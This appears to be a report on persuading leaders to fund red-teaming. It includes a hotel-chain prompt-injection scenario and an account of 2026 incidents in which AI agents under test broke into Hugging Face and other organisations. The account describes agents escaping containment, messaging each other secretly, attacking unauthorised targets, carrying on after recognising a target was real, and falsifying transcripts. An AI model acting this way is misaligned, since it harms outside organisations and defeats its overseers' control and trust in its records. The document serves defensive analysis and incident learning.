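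Officials did draft emergency legislation afterwards, which helped them write the Coronavirus Act 2020. But much of the other follow-up work stopped when departments moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

This competing demand is an obvious and strong alternative explanation for the failure to act. But the Pentagon also faced a huge competing demand, the Year 2000 bug, and still created its task force. The difficulty of the remedy may explain part of the difference, since giving 24 people authority over computer networks is far easier than finding enough carers and hospital beds for a pandemic. Britain also had no equivalent of Solar Sunrise, a small real event that showed the danger was real while there was still time to prepare.

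Britain would not have been ready for Covid-19 even if it had acted on every lesson from the exercise, because the exercise had rehearsed a flu pandemic. Critics later blamed the government for relying on a flu plan, and the former chief medical officer Sally Davies said she regretted it, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

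In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry called for a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent statutory body responsible for preparedness. It also called on each government to publish its findings within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. These deadlines would have made it much harder to set aside the lessons of Cygnus. In its June 2025 update, the UK Government (2025) marked the recommendation on preparedness reports as closed, but not those on regular exercises or on publishing their lessons.

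### How far the comparison goes

Two cases can't show what makes leaders act, especially when they are well known because they ended so differently. The countries, dangers and costs differed, and only one exercise was soon followed by a real attack. Much of the American record is still secret. Campbell and the head of the red team have campaigned to release more of it, and they naturally believe the exercise mattered.

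A company could learn more from its own records by noting whether each of its last 30 serious findings had a cost estimate, a named owner, a deadline and a recent incident to support it, then checking which ones it fixed. Until then, the two exercises offer reasonable advice, which is to show the weakness on the company's own systems, tell the people who would have to respond, and bring a plan as well as a warning.

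### A request that leaders can answer

Imagine a hotel chain whose AI assistant reads guests' messages, changes bookings and pays refunds. Its red team wants €150,000 for a test. "We need to improve our AI security" gives the leaders nothing to decide, so the team starts with a named scenario:

On the Friday before a holiday weekend, hidden instructions in one guest's message make the assistant cancel other guests' bookings, and nobody notices for several hours.

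The team then shows the chief operating officer a small demonstration on a copy of the chain's own system, in which a message from one invented guest cancels another's booking. The team should also tell her how many attempts failed before one worked. The demonstration proves only that the first step is possible. The €150,000 would pay for finding out whether the same weakness could affect thousands of bookings.

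A range of losses comes next. If the assistant can cancel 2,000 bookings an hour, and each cancellation costs €500 in refunds and replacement rooms, the loss is €1 million if staff notice after one hour, €5 million after five hours and €20 million after twenty. The range shows that faster detection would reduce the loss.

The request ends with a decision for the chief operating officer, who must choose by 14 November whether to pay for a test in January and set aside €200,000 for repairs. If the test finds the flaw, the head of bookings must fix it by 31 March. The request includes the repair money because a finding without a budget could go unaddressed, as lessons from Cygnus did. It should also include the test plan, since Congress turned down the Pentagon for lack of one.

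### What the test is worth

The red team thinks there is a 20% chance that the chain-wide flaw exists. It assumes that the flaw would cost €5 million if nobody fixed it, that the test has a 60% chance of finding it, and that a repair would cost €200,000 and fix the flaw completely.

The chance that the flaw exists and the test finds it is 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. In that case the chain spends €200,000 to avoid a €5 million loss, saving €4.8 million. The average saving is 12% of €4.8 million, or €576,000. After paying €150,000 for the test, the chain is €426,000 better off on average.

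Nobody can know that the chance is exactly 20%, but the leaders don't need to agree on it. The test breaks even when the chance of a flaw, multiplied by 0.6 × €4.8 million, equals €150,000. That happens at 5.2%, so the leaders need only decide whether the chance is above about 5%. The size of the loss can matter more:

| Loss if nobody fixes the flaw | Average net value of the test |
|---|---|
| €1 million | −€54,000 |
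| €5 million | €426,000 |
| €20 million | €2,226,000 |

The test is worth paying for if the loss would exceed €1.45 million, which the chain would reach after about an hour and a half of unnoticed cancellations. If staff would certainly notice sooner, the chain should spend the money on something else.

Three other points could change the decision. The first is whether the chain needs to know where the flaw is, since testing is most useful when nobody knows what to repair. If the €200,000 repair, perhaps a strict limit on cancellations, would work on any version of the problem, the chain should skip the test and make the repair now. That avoids an expected loss of €1 million and leaves the chain €800,000 better off.

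The calculation also assumes that managers fix the problems the test finds. If they fixed only half of them, the average value would fall to €138,000, and if they fixed fewer than about 26%, the test would lose money. A company that often ignores its red team's findings should start acting on them before it buys more tests.

Finally, if the test finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 20% to about 9%. That is still above 5%, so a second test would be worth about €112,000 on average, provided the new testers had the same 60% chance of finding a flaw the first ones missed. After two clean tests, the chance would be just under 4%, and a third test wouldn't pay.

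All these calculations assume that every unfixed flaw leads to a loss. If outsiders found and used only half of these flaws, the average loss per flaw would be €2.5 million and the first test would be worth €126,000. The team should state this assumption in the request, because a finance director who discovers it independently may stop trusting the rest.

### Law and insurance as arguments

A legal duty can settle whether to test, as it does for large European banks. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, to carry out and document adversarial testing. The duty applies to the developer, so it wouldn't normally cover a hotel chain that rents such a model for its booking assistant. A red team that claims otherwise in its request will lose credibility when a lawyer reads it.

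Laws that require an audit offer weaker support. An auditor may ask whether the company has a testing policy and followed it, and a narrow test every year could satisfy that. The red team can still use an audit date as a deadline. It should name the exact duty, when that duty starts to bind the company, and the evidence the test would supply.

Insurance can strengthen or weaken the case for testing. Since January 2026, standard wording from the insurance data company Verisk has allowed American insurers to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A company with that exclusion would have to pay for the loss itself, so it has more reason to test. The red team should ask the finance department to get written confirmation from the insurer of whether the policy would cover the named scenario.

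If the policy does cover it, the financial argument for testing can disappear. With insurance for everything above €500,000, the hotel chain would lose only that amount, and the test would cost the chain €114,000 more on average than it saved. Guests would still arrive to find no room, so a board that cares about them should look at the total harm as well as the company's share. Because the insurer bears most of the remaining loss, the chain could also ask for a lower premium in return for testing.

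### Is this alarmism?

Leaders who remember a few failed predictions of disaster have good reason to doubt the next one. In 1998 a security researcher told Nextgov that all 320 large infrastructure companies in his firm's study had predicted a "catastrophic event" from a cyberattack by 2000, but none occurred.

Hamre (1998) made a better argument in *Statement of The Honorable John J. Hamre*. He told Congress, "I don't think the sky is falling", and said that an electronic attack would come but wasn't imminent. He compared preparing for it to building battleships in the years before Pearl Harbor. The ships took so long to build that the Navy had to order them before it knew it would need them. The hotel chain's request should be equally calm. It should state the chance of a flaw and give a range of possible losses that includes the loss at which testing isn't worthwhile.

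A vivid scenario can distort estimates of that chance even if everyone is honest. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high. The extra detail made the story more believable, but it made the event less likely, because relations could also break down without an invasion.

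People can make the same error with money. Eric Johnson and colleagues reported in 1993 that people offered slightly more, on average, for flight insurance against death by terrorism than for insurance against death from any cause. But when Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed experiments on vividness in 1982, they found little evidence that vivid information persuades people more than dull information does. The main danger seems to be a plausible chain of details rather than vivid language.

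Eligible Receiver had plenty of those, including three hostile states, a hijacked ship and hostages. The real intruders eight months later were teenagers. The exercise's lessons were still useful because the scenario was right about the weakness, even though it was wrong about the attacker. A red team can reduce the distortion by asking for estimates before it tells the story or gives the demonstration. It should also ask about the general event, which for the hotel chain is thousands of wrong cancellations for any reason. If someone gives the holiday weekend attack a higher chance than that, the story has distorted their estimate.

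### Common failures and quiet years

Another objection is that preparing for worst cases takes money from fixing the faults customers meet every day. This can happen. The hotel chain might spend its whole budget on the holiday weekend while its assistant gives 50 guests a week the wrong check-in time. It should set aside part of the budget for common faults before anyone presents a dramatic scenario, just as the bank in the earlier example should still find money to correct its fee promises.

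The two kinds of work can also overlap. Once the Pentagon's task force existed, it led the department's preparations for Year 2000 problems, which had nothing to do with foreign hackers. An alarm for mass cancellations would likewise go off whether an attack or a faulty software update caused them. When two repairs reduce the worst case equally, the chain should choose the one that also prevents ordinary problems. Cygnus shows the danger of preparing so closely for one version of a disaster that the plan fits no other.

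The last objection is that nothing has happened yet. A short period without an incident is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the hotel chain had a 20% chance of a serious incident each year, it would have a 64% chance of getting through two years without one (0.8 × 0.8). Three whole calendar years passed between Cygnus and the pandemic, and at the end of each one an official could truthfully have said that the warning hadn't come true.

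## The 2026 AI tests that reached outside companies

After July 2026, AI companies could no longer say that their models had never broken into an outside company during a test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software when agents running on them reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta reported that their own models had entered other companies' systems during tests. Nobody had ordered these attacks, and none of the targets had agreed to take part.

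The companies were measuring AI ability with some of the usual safeguards switched off, rather than looking for faults in a product. But a red team runs the same risk whenever it tests an agent that can act on a network.

### The warnings before Hugging Face

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and OpenAI's longer technical report, both published on 26 August 2026.

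| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace the activity to a test and advise that it needn't stop |
| 5 July | Security staff open an incident after an outage and begin repairs |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
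| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unknown AI agent has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its tests with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

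About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the tests.

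Each agent's task was to break into a specific piece of software, and OpenAI relied on technical barriers to confine the agent to that target. Some agents reasoned that Hugging Face was outside the task and refused to take part in attacking it, while others reached the same conclusion and attacked anyway. Google limits its human testers to systems its parent company owns, but a written limit like that isn't enough when an agent does the testing.

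The 27 June decision is the hardest to defend because the staff on call had already worked out that agents were leaving each other messages and using a shared service to move around the network. In July, the leaders handling the outage didn't understand the significance of those messages, although another team at the company had seen some in May. The people who could have stopped the tests lacked some of the information their colleagues had.

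Warnings look clearer afterwards, and OpenAI's staff had never seen an attack like this. But pausing a test is usually cheap. For example, if a pause costs $20,000 in staff and computing time and prevents a $5 million loss whenever the alert is real, pausing is worthwhile if more than one alert in 250 is real (20,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = 0.4%). Staff can't be expected to work this out in the middle of the night, so the company should decide beforehand which alerts stop a test.

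The test's design also contributed. There were 198 tasks out of 898 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. METR found that some were impossible by mistake. Agents that had no honest way to succeed kept looking for other ways, so keeping a test contained includes checking that its tasks can be done.

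Hugging Face detected and contained the attack itself. It reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents had first got into Hugging Face's live systems nine days before OpenAI told the company who was responsible.

### Anthropic's three organisations

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the 141,006 runs reviewed had led to break-ins at three organisations. The earliest dated from April.

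All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model, Claude, had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a piece of secret information. Claude had internet access because Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor running the environment, had misunderstood each other. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and they set no limit on where it could look.

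In the most serious case, the test's fictional company had the same name as a real website. Over four runs, Claude broke into the real company's systems and reached several hundred rows of live data. Searching for the name before the test could have prevented the confusion. In another case, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. In the third case, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one.

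The three models behaved differently when they encountered signs that a target was real. The oldest continued the attack. The second suspected that it was on the real internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest eventually stopped. Anthropic finds this mildly encouraging but warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. Even the newest model broke in before it stopped, so a red team shouldn't count on an agent to notice that a test has gone wrong.

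Anthropic began the review on Thursday 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had found all three cases by Friday. It notified the organisations on Monday 27 July, at least 88 days after any break-in that happened in April. The two organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its account on 30 July.

The weekend delay is harder to excuse than the months before it, when Anthropic didn't know about the cases. Claude had taken passwords or similar credentials in at least two of them, and an organisation won't know to replace its credentials until it learns they were taken. Anthropic could have sent a short warning on Friday and the details later.

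### Meta, OpenAI and a shared contractor

On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked another organisation during a test, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Irregular was again the contractor and again hadn't blocked internet access. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model had also changed the other company's internal systems.

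Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had also compromised outside organisations in tests with Irregular. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later said those incidents were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

Irregular stressed that its cases involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" (a sandbox is a sealed-off test environment). Anthropic's account supports this, since Claude used a connection that was already open. But an open connection is the easiest kind of fault to find. Either company could have checked for one before the test began by trying to load a web page from inside the environment.

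Anthropic says it is fixing the problem as though it alone were responsible. That is the right approach, because the organisations that Claude broke into had no contract with anyone involved. When several AI companies use the same contractor, one wrong assumption can spoil all their tests, so each company should check the contractor's environment itself, even if a competitor has just used it without trouble.

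### What outsiders have confirmed

Hugging Face and OpenAI each found evidence for the basic facts of the attack. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, and some of the credentials it had replaced matched those that OpenAI found among the agents' files. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That supports OpenAI's claim that the models had no malicious aim, although the break-in was no less serious for Hugging Face.

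METR's investigation is the best outside evidence, but OpenAI set important limits on it. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in total. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any information that wasn't public. OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were out of scope, so METR couldn't say whether staff should have stopped the tests in June.

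METR took no fee, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. It says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. It also admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions. The admission makes METR more credible, but it shows why an investigator shouldn't need the goodwill of the company it investigates.

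In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of what they did. The changes were small, but they mean that an agent's transcript can't be treated as complete evidence of its actions.

Other claims still rest on the companies' word. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it also says it improved its monitors with hindsight, so the claim doesn't show how well they would catch an unfamiliar attack. Anthropic says its cases were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. That seems fair for the open connection, but less so for the model that identified its target as real and kept going.

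The total number of incidents is disputed. In a complaint filed on 16 November, California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had publicly reported only 27, according to IBTimes UK. No court has tested the claim, and the figure is not a count of successful attacks. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

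### Pauses and new rules

OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work using the family of models behind most of the attack, though it found one more version still running on 29 July. In August it announced a pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) on the models it planned to release. The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* says the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

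OpenAI also made some rules that were meant to last. In all training and evaluations, it now requires monitoring of the reasoning of any model that can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. If staff can't establish that one of the most serious alerts is false within 30 minutes of receiving it, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

Less than a month later, an agent got out of another training run. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes on 20 September but that the run continued for two more hours before anyone stepped in. If so, either the rule didn't cover that kind of alert or people didn't follow it. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.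 The second pause suggests that OpenAI hadn't fixed enough during the first.

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations as well as its own. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It moved about 150 engineers as part of its response. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also describes the halt in training as temporary. Reassigning people may do more good than a pause, since a pause helps only if someone uses the time for repairs. But a company can move engineers back without announcing it, so outsiders can't easily check whether the change has lasted.

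### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company would do the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for embedded evaluators. Outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. The Hugging Face attack came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so tests of finished products couldn't have caught it. Apollo wants to do this work itself, but its argument fits the dates, since the first warning signs appeared during training in May.

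Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. The team's six members have company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms are much better than those METR had at OpenAI in August.

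Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs permission to publish. Anthropic directly pays Accenture, the consultancy it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company they evaluate. They are right, because an evaluator with a large contract to protect has a reason to be lenient.

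Anthropic compared METR's position with that of the inspectors whom regulators keep permanently in the largest banks. The comparison leaves out that a bank can't remove its inspectors, whereas Anthropic let METR in voluntarily.

OpenAI moved more slowly, signing agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the arrangement as meeting the White House accord and did not mention that promise.

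Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed that accord, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It is voluntary, and the companies still largely decide what outsiders see and which risks they investigate. OpenAI's agreements show the danger that a company can meet a weak common standard while doing less than it promised a few weeks earlier.

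By late November, METR was working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed up for a first round of assessments, so the September promises had led to some action. The companies had made a shared commitment in the accord, but it included no means of enforcement.

### Did harm move leaders where forecasts hadn't?

The timing suggests that the attack on another company prompted OpenAI and Anthropic to act. OpenAI kept testing after the warnings in May, June and early July, but shut down a whole family of models within days of learning that its agents had attacked the company. Anthropic searched its old test runs only after OpenAI's announcement.

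There were warnings about agents before that. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on access to companies' most capable internal models and on what the companies told METR about their monitoring. METR had also documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

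But leaders responded to harm only after it was discovered. Claude broke into a company's systems in April, and Anthropic, unaware of the break-in, changed nothing for about three months. OpenAI discovered the harm in its case just after the victim had made the attack public. A company that can't detect what its agents do could have several incidents without learning anything from them.

OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards partly because of what its next model, Astra, might be able to do. Specialists had already tried embedded evaluation before the attack. METR's spring report used findings from an embedded red-teaming exercise, and Anthropic had worked with METR on several reviews over the previous year. The attack probably led leaders to adopt the practice more quickly and on a larger scale.

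Legal pressure is another possible cause. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By early October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, had opened an inquiry into the industry. A private lawsuit also sought to prevent a repeat of the attack, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). OpenAI said the case was without merit. These actions came too late to explain the July shutdowns, but they may have encouraged the September promises and the November agreements.

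On balance, the evidence suggests that leaders acted faster after harm became public than they had after warnings, especially when they already had a remedy available. A red team can cite these cases in its funding request, but it should say which of its company's systems have the same weakness.

### Before an agent touches a network

Most of the failures had simple organisational causes, and a red team of any size can check for them.

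1. List every system the agent may touch and its owner. Get written permission for any that belong to someone else, and make sure that the names and web addresses in the scenario don't belong to a real organisation.
2. Ask someone who didn't build the test environment to try to reach the internet from it before each round of tests. Do this even if a contractor runs the environment.
3. Tell the agent accurately what access it has and which systems are off limits. This may make the test less realistic, but Anthropic thinks clearer instructions would probably have kept Claude off the internet.
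4. Check that every task can be done, and let the agent report that it is stuck without counting this as misconduct.
5. Monitor the test while it runs, and keep a separate log that the agent can't alter.
6. Give the person on call the power to stop the test without asking anyone. Only a named executive should be able to restart it, after reading every earlier warning about that environment.
7. Decide who will contact outsiders if something goes wrong. They should send a first warning the same day, even if the facts are incomplete.
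8. After an incident, search old tests for the same failure and have an outsider check the results. The outsider should be free to publish them.

For the hotel chain's test in January, these checks might take two people a couple of days. They would give the invented guests email addresses that the chain controls, replace the payment company with a stand-in and confirm that the assistant can't contact any other hotel. The duty manager would have a phone number for the payment company's security staff and permission to shut the test down at any hour.
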